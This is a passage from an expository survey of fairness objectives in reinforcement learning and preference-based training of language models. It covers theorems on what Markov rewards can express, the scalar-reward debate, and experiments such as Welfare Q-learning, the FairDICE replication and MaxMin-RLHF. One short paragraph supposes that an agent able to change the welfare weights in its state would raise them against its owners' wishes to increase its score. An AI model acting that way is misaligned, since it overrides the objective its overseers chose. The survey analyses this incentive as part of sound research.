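The last column contains only zeros because each step leaves one person with nothing. All three methods select the same best policy if the welfare function is a weighted sum, but they can select different ones otherwise.

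Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose the expected welfare of the actual totals because they don't want to call a policy fair when it is fair on average but unfair in every run, as in the single toss. Mertens and colleagues think the choice depends on the case. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average performance, while a patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about how it turns out.

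They also argue that several timescales can matter in the same problem. In their example, a firm assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random variation. The most skilled worker gets about 17.5 units a day from the most toxic task. This is below 25, the dose around which harm from a single day rises fastest, but over 30 days it adds up to 525, well above the corresponding monthly dose of 400. If the next most skilled worker takes over on some days, the first worker's total falls, but the second gets about 28 units on each of those days. Sharing the exposure more evenly over the month can therefore give someone too much in a day.

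Timing matters even if fairness depends only on running totals. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, people in B wait two months for any doses. Alamdari and colleagues therefore define versions of fairness that are assessed at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, or whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

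Scoring the split after every step can change which outcomes the objective favors. Suppose the designer multiplies Ruth's and Karl's running totals after each of the four steps and adds up the products. Alternating scores 0 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and serving Ruth twice and then Karl twice scores 6. Serving Karl once and then Ruth three times also scores 6, so a final split of three to one ties with an equal one.

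Keeping a record of past service can also take a lot of computation, because the number of possible records grows from 15 with two users and four steps to about 47 trillion with ten users and 100 steps. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a compromise in which benefits count for less as they get older. This keeps the running totals within a fixed range, but it also weakens the claims of people the agent neglected long ago, since their records come to look almost like everyone else's.

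### Which axiom a fairness aim breaks

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out what conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. It treats a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onward, the lottery it produces is always ranked at least as high as the other's.

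If the ranking satisfies the four conditions of expected utility, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility from that step. Rewarding the change in Ruth and Karl's product is an example. Bowling and colleagues point out that defining rewards this way makes the hypothesis trivially true if rewards can depend on the whole history. But an agent or observer with limited memory may not be able to calculate such a reward.

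A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories, *A* and *B*, and put the same step *t* before each of them. The axiom requires the difference in their utilities to change only by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, that depends on the added step:

*u*(*t*, then *A*) − *u*(*t*, then *B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

They state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, so that it doesn't presuppose utilities. They prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount γ that may vary from step to step, represents it. The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest.

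Maximising the product breaks the fifth axiom when the agent observes only one state. Let *A* be "serve Ruth" and *B* be "serve Karl". Each gives a product of 0, so the difference is 0. If the agent has already served Ruth once, *A* leads to (2, 0) and *B* to (1, 1). The products are then 0 and 1, and no factor can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1.

The other four axioms hold as long as the designer ranks lotteries by their expected product. Adding the running totals to the observations then solves the problem, because the reward can depend on those totals. Bowling and colleagues also allow the designer to observe more than the agent, so she could track the totals herself and send only the rewards. An agent without memory would then receive the right rewards, but it still couldn't tell whose turn it was.

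Memory does not help if the designer ranks lotteries by the product of expected totals. Always serving Ruth and always serving Karl both score 0, while tossing a coin once to choose between them scores 4. This ranking violates independence, as the earlier ex ante objectives did. A scalar reward can therefore express the ex post version of this aim but not the ex ante version.

A floor on expected totals, a version of Rescher's utility floor, also violates independence. Suppose Karl's expected total must be at least 1, and among options that meet this floor, an option is better if it has a higher expected total for both people.

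| Option | Expected totals | Meets the floor? | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | Yes | 3 |
| Q | (4, 0) | No | 4 |
| Even chance of P or (0, 4) | (1, 2.5) | Yes | 3.5 |
| Even chance of Q or (0, 4) | (2, 2) | Yes | 4 |

P ranks above Q, but mixing each with (0, 4) reverses the ranking. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and show that such constraints can also violate continuity. A floor on people's actual totals doesn't have to cause this problem, because the designer can average a score like the one used earlier for Rescher's floor.

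Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, apply the point about constraints to living things. They accept that having several drives, such as hunger and temperature control, does not refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed function can combine them. The difficulty is that drives often work as limits that the animal must stay within. Their example is gathering food while keeping the risk of death below a set limit. That goal violates independence, because risk is a probability and mixing strategies changes it. A limit on body temperature itself would not violate independence.

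Sidgwick's tie-breaker violates continuity, as the discussion of lexical priority showed, so it needs two ordered rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem about ordered lists to rewards added over time, provided that the ranking is also memoryless. A ranking is memoryless if past events never change which of two continuations is better, except when an event makes all continuations equally good. A tie-breaker based on the gap in lifetime totals fails this condition, because serving Karl next narrows the gap only if he has had less than Ruth so far. It therefore also needs a state that records past service.

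### What several rewards can express

An agent can also receive a list of rewards, one for each user. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider objectives that rank policies by the users' expected totals. They find that a single Markov reward, with the same states, actions and discount factor, can rank all the policies in the same order only if the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of the users' rewards. Such a reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the lowest expected total, except in special cases such as when the same user has the lowest total under every policy.

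Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to Harsanyi's, but it isn't simply an application of his, because his premises cover every lottery over outcomes and theirs cover only those that some policy can produce. Adding a record of past service to the state doesn't avoid the result for objectives based on expected totals, since the theorem also applies to the larger set of states.

If the designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, rather than the whole ranking to match, some Markov reward will achieve this, provided the policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate reply that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. With the earlier reward based on the step number, for example, an agent that failed to find the alternating plan could choose a 3–1 split over a 2–2 split.

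Maximizing a weighted sum can also rule out compromises. Fan and colleagues note that with equal weights, a policy that gives two users 10 and 0 scores higher than one that gives them 4 each. If a third policy gives them 0 and 10, then with any weights that add up to 1, one of the lopsided policies scores at least 5, while the equal one scores 4. They also describe a delivery company whose engineers raise the weights on neglected areas, after which the agent neglects other areas. However, tossing a coin between the lopsided policies gives each user an expected total of 5, so the equal policy is a better choice only for someone who cares about the totals users actually receive.

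Skalse and Abate also prove that if the discount factor is at least ½, no Markov reward has a total that equals a curved increasing function, such as the square root or logarithm, of a single other reward's total for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. So a designer generally can't change the reward for each action to make an extra unit count for less when a person already has a lot. She can do so in an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, because the state then identifies everything that happened before it.

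A more modest demand is that a reward separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones without ranking them further. David Abel and his co-authors showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that a Markov reward sometimes cannot do even this. Suppose an agent alternates forever between a morning state and an evening state. A policy is acceptable if it serves one of two people in the morning and the other in the evening.

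1. The value of a policy is the value of its morning choice plus the value of its evening choice.
2. The two acceptable policies together contain the same choices as the two unacceptable ones, which serve one person all the time. The two pairs therefore have the same combined value.
3. The acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, since their combined value would then be higher.

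*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves a problem of this kind with several rewards, each with a minimum for its expected sum. Suppose Ruth and Karl each get a reward of 1 every time they are served, the discount factor is 0.9 and the minimum for each person is 2. Each acceptable policy gives one person a discounted total of about 5.3 and the other about 4.7, so both exceed the minimum. An unacceptable policy gives one person 10 and the other 0.

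Miura proves that minimums like these can separate any acceptable policies from any unacceptable ones if the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy has the same expected behaviour as an unacceptable one. The designer needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy. Random policies are harder to exclude. Tossing a coin every morning and every evening produces expected behaviour halfway between the two acceptable policies. If both of those policies meet a set of minimums, the coin-tossing policy meets them too, however many rewards the designer adds.

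Several rewards can be hard to combine even without a concern for equality. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, derives this from a set of axioms for objectives with different discount factors. For example, suppose that Ruth's factor is 0.9 and Karl's is 0.5, and that a service is worth 1 to Ruth or 1.5 to Karl. At the start, serving Karl adds more to the sum. One step later, the discounted values are 0.9 for Ruth and 0.75 for Karl, so serving Ruth adds more. The reward therefore has to depend on how much time has passed, even though the designer wants only the largest discounted total.

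Fair chances raise another difficulty because they depend on what could have happened. Skalse and Abate call goals that depend on possibilities "modal", such as always remaining able to return to the starting state. If the designer knows how the environment works, she can write an ordinary reward that ranks policies by such a goal. But if the goal really depends on possibilities, no single reward works in every environment. A reward for giving Karl a fair chance would similarly have to change if the coin turned out to be biased.

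### The dispute over scalar rewards

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. They hold that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regard methods for handling several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also argue that a weighted sum can't represent every trade-off.

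Silver and colleagues are right that a scalar reward can express weighted combinations of objectives. With enough memory, it can express many other combinations, including the product of Ruth's and Karl's actual totals. But Vamplew and colleagues are right that it can't express lexical priority on a continuous scale. Their argument about generality is less convincing, because a list of rewards doesn't determine what the agent should do. The agent also needs a rule for comparing lists, and if its ranking satisfies the five axioms of Bowling and colleagues, one Markov reward is enough. As they observe, several rewards are more expressive only for goals that break at least one axiom.

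Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences, and preferences to the meanings those sentences express. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, so asking whether a scalar "captures" fairness is misleading until we specify the ranking it should express. They also think there may be many ways to connect rewards to preferences beyond those in the existing theorems. They add that expressiveness is only one consideration, since Markov rewards also make planning and learning easier.

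Vamplew and colleagues also cite biological evidence that animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, which respond on different timescales. This describes how animals work, but it does not rule out representing an animal's choices with a single number. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) accepts their conclusion that one scalar cannot adequately match human motivation, but acknowledges that rewards with several parts are complicated to design.

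Their argument about flexibility would apply even if a scalar could express every objective. Suppose an agent has learned two policies, with totals of (10, 2) and (5, 5) for Ruth and Karl, and maximises the plain sum. It chooses the first, by 12 to 10. If its owners then decide that Karl's welfare should count double, the scores become 14 and 15, and the agent should switch to the second. It can work this out immediately if it has stored both people's totals, but not if it has stored only the scores 12 and 10, because a score of 12 could also have come from (2, 10), which would now score 22.

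A defender of scalar rewards can include the weights in the state, as Hamidi and Deacon suggest for weights that vary with context, and train the agent on many different weights. This works if the designers can anticipate the changes and can do the extra training. Separate rewards have a similar limit, since they don't help if the owners start to care about a third person whose welfare the agent has never tracked.

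Including the weights in the state creates a further problem if the agent can influence them. In the example, doubling Karl's weight raises the best available score from 12 to 15. An agent that maximises this score has a reason to double the weight whether or not its owners want that.

Vamplew and colleagues go further and argue that scalar rewards would be undesirable for building general AI even if they were sufficient, because they risk unsafe or unethical behaviour. An agent has no reason to protect anything that its reward omits. That is a serious risk, but a list of rewards can also omit something important. A list does let people see how the agent is doing on each aim and change the balance between them.

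Learning a reward from human judgements loses some of this information. In a common method, people compare pairs of an AI system's responses, and developers fit a single score to their choices. *LEMUR* (2026) argues that this can conflate distinct criteria. If some people favour the largest total and others the most equal distribution, the fitted score is a compromise between the two, and developers may be unable to separate them later. *LEMUR* instead learns a separate reward from each kind of feedback and trains a set of policies with different trade-offs between these rewards, so people can choose the balance after training.

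## What happens when learning systems are given such objectives

Researchers have trained learning systems on many of these functions, first in simple simulations and later with language models. The experiments give some idea of how much a fairer objective reduces total reward, and they show several ways training can fail.

### Traffic lights and taxis

In an early experiment, Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to control the traffic lights at a simulated intersection with eight lanes. One was trained to minimize the average waiting time over all lanes, and the other to optimize a generalized Gini function, which gives more weight to the lanes with the longest waits. Over 20 runs, the average wait was 420.72 simulator steps for the first agent and 427.05 for the second, about 1.5 per cent longer, but the second agent made waiting times much more even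 across the lanes. Weng calls these results preliminary. If every lane counts equally, a driver on a busy road counts for less than a driver on a quiet one.

Fan and colleagues maximize the Nash function of the totals that users actually receive. Their method, Welfare Q-Learning, adapts a standard procedure in which the agent keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each state. Here each table entry is a list with one estimate per user. Learning proceeds as follows:

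1. The agent keeps a running total of the reward each user has received so far.
2. For each available action, it adds the estimated future rewards to the running totals and calculates the welfare of the result. It usually takes the action with the highest welfare, but sometimes acts at random in order to explore.
3. It observes the reward for each user and the state that follows.
4. In the new state, it finds the list of future rewards with the highest welfare. It discounts that list, adds the rewards it has just observed, and moves the old table entry part of the way towards the result.

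Suppose Ruth has received 6 so far and Karl 1, and there is no discounting. The first of two actions is expected to bring future rewards of 3 for Ruth and 1 for Karl, and the second 0 for Ruth and 3 for Karl. The first action is better if only future rewards count, because their product is 3 rather than 0. Adding the rewards already received gives totals of (9, 2) and (6, 4), with products of 18 and 24, so the agent takes the second action and helps Karl.

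The method has a weakness in step 4, which ignores the running totals. The table therefore predicts what would happen if the agent ignored those totals from then on, even though it uses them in step 2. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates settle on fixed values, but this doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is the best one.

An agent that forgets who has already been rewarded can do very badly when there are many users. In one example, one of *n* users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1, and the agent must then give 1 to everyone except one person of its choice. An agent that remembers the first winner can leave that person out, so everyone ends with 1. An agent without memory has to guess, and it is right once in *n* times. Otherwise somebody gets nothing and the product of the users' rewards is zero, which happens nine times out of ten when there are ten users.

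Fan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that carries one passenger at a time. Each route counts as a user and earns 30 points per delivery. They compared it with three alternatives:

- a weighted sum, using the weights that did best on Nash welfare in a search
- a mixture that serves one route for a fixed period and then switches to the next
- an agent that uses the same table as Welfare Q-Learning but ignores the running totals.

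On average over 50 runs, the weighted sum earned the most in total, mainly from the shortest routes, but had the lowest Nash welfare. No set of weights produced deliveries on every route. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total. The mixture came close to Welfare Q-Learning on Nash welfare, but only after a separate search for the best switching interval, which was 227 steps. Welfare Q-Learning also learned more slowly as the number of routes grew.

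In a second test, agents gathered gold, gems and swords that appeared at random. The weighted-sum agent largely ignored swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword from 10 to 50, it collected swords and neglected gems instead, while the Nash agent's collection hardly changed. This stability is an advantage if the reward scales are arbitrary, but if a sword really is worth five times as much as a gem, the Nash agent fails to respond to useful information. The "users" in this test are also kinds of object, so collecting them evenly doesn't make the result fair to anyone.

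### Why the product is hard to maximize

Fan and colleagues prove that even approximately maximizing the expected Nash function is computationally intractable. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing indivisible items among people who value them differently. Suppose an agent sees the items one at a time and gives each to one person, whose reward is the item's value to them. A policy is then a way of dividing the items, so an algorithm that always found a nearly optimal policy would also find a nearly optimal division.

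Euiwoong Lee showed in 2017 that this division problem is "APX-hard", which means that no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain fixed factor of the best answer, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Maximizing the plain sum is easy because each item can go to whoever values it most, but with a product, the best recipient of one item depends on who gets the others.

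The ex ante version, which multiplies expected totals, is easier to optimize because chance can even out indivisible shares. Suppose Ruth and Karl both value three items at 5, 3 and 3. The best division gives one of them 5 and the other 6, for a product of 30. Tossing a coin for the larger share gives each an expected 5.5, for a product of 30.25. Fan and colleagues note that an algorithm can efficiently compute the best random policy for this version. The other version, which a scalar reward can express given a record of past service, is therefore harder to optimize.

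The hardness result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't rule out good solutions to a particular taxi problem. But optimizing a suitable reward may be much harder than writing it down.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, study ex ante objectives when the agent doesn't know how its environment works. They measure regret, the gap between the best policy's score and that of the policy in use, summed over all episodes. For the minimum and the Gini function, their upper bound on regret doesn't depend on the number of users. For the product, they prove that regret can grow exponentially with that number.

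Much of this growth comes from the scale of the product. If each of *n* users can receive up to *H*, the product can be as large as *H*ⁿ, so even a proportionally small error can be a large number. If we divide each upper bound by the largest possible score, the bound for the product is only *n* times the bound for the minimum. The exponential growth is therefore a weaker reason to avoid the Nash function than it first appears.

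Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy with the highest product gives each user at least 1/*n* of what they would get from the policy with the highest minimum, where *n* is the number of users. With ten users, this guarantees each user only a tenth of that amount.

### Forgetting old allocations

Keeping everyone's running total gets harder as time passes, since a person who can gain up to 1 unit per step may have any total from 0 to 10,000 after 10,000 steps. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* avoids this by shrinking the old total before adding the latest benefit:

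new total = γ × old total + latest benefit

For any γ below 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), however long the process lasts. When γ is 0.9, the limit is 10 and a past benefit loses half its weight in about 7 steps. When γ is 0.99, the limit is 100 and the halving takes about 69 steps.

Discounting also changes what the agent treats as fair. In one of the paper's examples, Alice receives resources for ten steps before Bob arrives. An agent with a full memory then favours Bob until he catches up, which may be unfair to Alice because Bob wasn't there to share with. Discounting reduces this effect, but it would reduce Bob's compensation just as much if he had been there and the agent had neglected him, because the totals don't record why he received nothing.

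In the experiment, an agent handed out two resources among ten people at each step. Two people always valued a resource at between 0.8 and 1, and the other eight at between 0 and 1. The reward gave 90 per cent of its weight to the change in a welfare function, either the minimum or the Nash function, and 10 per cent to immediate benefit. The researchers varied the episode length from 100 to 10,000 steps, trained each agent ten times and measured inequality using the true, undiscounted totals.

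| Memory | Result |
|---|---|
| None | High inequality at every length |
| Full | Fair up to about 500 steps, but no better than no memory at 10,000 |
| Discounted | Low inequality even at 10,000 steps, with a suitable γ |

Agents without memory kept choosing the two advantaged people, for a total benefit of about 1.8 per step. Choosing people at random would average only 1.16, so equal turns could reduce the total by about a third. A policy that serves people when they value the resource most can lose less.

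A γ of 0.9 was enough for the Nash welfare function, but the minimum welfare function needed 0.99 because its reward gives no signal unless the lowest total changes. In some runs with the minimum of average benefits, no agent learned a stable policy until the researchers raised the weight on fairness from 0.9 to 0.999.

These results show that full memory slows learning, but they don't show that it makes fair policies impossible to learn. Every agent trained for a million steps, which allows 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Some of the weaker agents were still improving when training stopped. The task also suits discounting because the same two people have the advantage throughout, so evening out recent benefits also evens out the totals. Repairing one large injustice from long ago would be a harder test of discounting.

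### A coding error

In medicine and some other fields, learning by trial and error is too dangerous, so an agent has to learn from records of past decisions. *FairDICE* (2025) adapts one such method to several goals, using the same family of functions as Atkinson. It reported competitive results on simulated robots, and its performance hardly changed across a wide range of settings for how closely the agent follows the recorded behaviour.

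Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, traced this stability to a programming error. The method is supposed to weight each recorded action and imitate those with higher weights more strongly. In the robot tasks, the code instead multiplied every action by the sum of all the weights, so two actions weighted 0.5 and 1.5 would both count at 2. The agent therefore just copied the recorded behaviour, unaffected by the fairness objective. The original researchers confirmed the error.

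The error did not affect the simpler tasks, where the replication largely supported the theory. The corrected program could learn fair policies that plain copying could not. But its results depended heavily on how closely it was set to follow the records, and no single setting worked well across tasks, which is a serious problem when nobody can safely test the settings in advance. The method showed promise in a task with 100 people in five groups, but was less reliable when the records came from policies that favoured one goal.

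The error went unnoticed because copying produced policies that looked reasonable. A balanced result is therefore weak evidence that a fairness objective works, unless the same system without that objective does worse.

### Language models and people who disagree

When developers fit one reward to the choices of people who disagree, the largest group influences it most. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) tested this with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, varying the groups' relative sizes in the training data. The figures below show how often the fitted reward predicted each group's choices.

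| Group sizes in training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The reward predicted the minority's choices worse than chance, since guessing would be right half the time. The simple average of the two groups' accuracy fell from 68.6 to 56.8 per cent. But if we weight the groups by their share of the training data, accuracy in the last row is still about 69 per cent. The single reward predicts most choices correctly, and its errors fall mainly on the minority.

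The paper's alternative first sorts users into groups and fits a separate reward to each. It then repeatedly adjusts the language model to help whichever group has the lowest reward. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model over the model before this training. Each cell gives the first group's figure, then the second's.

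| Pair of groups | Max-min | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5, 60.0 | 56.0, 52.0 | 55.1, 45.1 |
| Second pair | 54.5, 56.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 54.0, 46.0 |
| Third pair | 57.8, 55.6 | 55.9, 52.6 | 56.0, 45.0 |

Max-min improved the minority's figure by 10 to 15 points compared with the 10-to-1 reward, and the majority lost nothing. Across all the group sizes tested, the largest loss to a majority was about 1 point. The comparison with equal groups is more informative because the paper describes the max-min data as evenly divided. In that comparison, the second group gained 2 to 8 points and the first gained 1 or 2. The test had only 50 prompts, so each prompt counts for about 2 points and the smallest gains may be noise.

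In these figures, the single-reward models have a lower average score across the two groups than max-min, so they can't be maximizing that average. The experiment therefore shows that max-min can outperform a single, badly fitting reward. Measuring how much total welfare, if any, max-min gives up for fairness would require comparing it with a policy that does maximize the average.

Max-min has another difficulty when the worst-off group is also small, because that group's separate reward model is then trained on little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) let the groups' reward models share a layer that learns from everyone's choices, and then apply max-min as before. They tested this on film reviews, where the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted text that was mainly positive but also short. They also tested it on mathematics problems, where the majority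 mainly wanted short answers and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The scores below measure how well the responses suited the minority.

| Minority share | Reviews: max-min | Reviews: shared | Mathematics: max-min | Mathematics: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
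| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the groups' true preferences would score 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so both methods fall well short. Mukherjee and colleagues' method does worse than the other on mathematics when the minority makes up 15 or 20 per cent, although they describe it as consistently better. One possible reason is that a larger minority supplies enough data to train its own reward model. Max-min also scores lower with a 5 per cent minority than with a 1 per cent one, which suggests that chance differences between training runs matter too. The scores don't show what the majority gained or lost, because they cover only the minority.

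Another response to scarce data is to collect more of it from the people the model understands least. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) chooses whose feedback to collect by applying a welfare function to the quality of feedback from different kinds of people. Its mathematical guarantee covers this choice but not how well the trained model serves each group. *MPO* (2025) finds that training with several rewards is also unstable and computationally demanding, and proposes a way to combine preferences that takes less computation.

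A model can sometimes avoid the compromise by giving different groups different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single model that takes the user's group into account and needs only one comparison from each user. They measure distortion, the worst-case ratio of average welfare under the best fixed mix of responses to average welfare under the trained model. If the best mix would give a group an average welfare of 6 and the model gives it 4, the ratio is 1.5.

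Tests of the method used people's ratings of coffee and ratings generated by a language model. The method produced lower distortion in every group than methods that ignore groups. One of those was Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for an equilibrium in a game between responses and, despite its name, doesn't maximize the Nash welfare function.

No group has to lose here, because each group can get a different response. At a traffic light, by contrast, giving one road a green light makes another wait. The guarantee also covers only groups listed in advance, and only each group's average, so a minority within a group can still do badly.

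### What the scores measure

These experiments measure waiting times, deliveries, predicted preferences and ratings. They show how an objective divides those quantities, which may differ a good deal from welfare. Weng's 1.5 per cent is the clearest figure for a loss in the total, but an extra minute matters more to someone in an ambulance than to someone out for a drive. Win rates have a similar fault because they count a slight preference as much as a strong one.

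A more basic problem with max-min training of language models is that it compares levels of reward between groups, but choices between pairs of responses don't reveal those levels. In the usual model, the chance that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards therefore doesn't change how well they fit its choices.

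| Response | Fitted rewards | After adding 5 for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| X | (3, 1) | (3, 6) |
| Y | (2, 2) | (2, 7) |

Y has the higher minimum with the original numbers and X has it after the change, although everyone's choices are the same. X and Y have equal sums both times, as expected from the earlier rescaling of Karl's welfare. But people who choose more consistently get larger differences in their fitted rewards, and therefore more influence on the sum, even if they don't care more about the result.

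Developers can set the zero point of each group's reward scale by convention, for example at the average reward for the untrained model's responses. Max-min then helps the group that has gained least from training. The model may have served that group well from the start, while another group has gained more but is still worse off.
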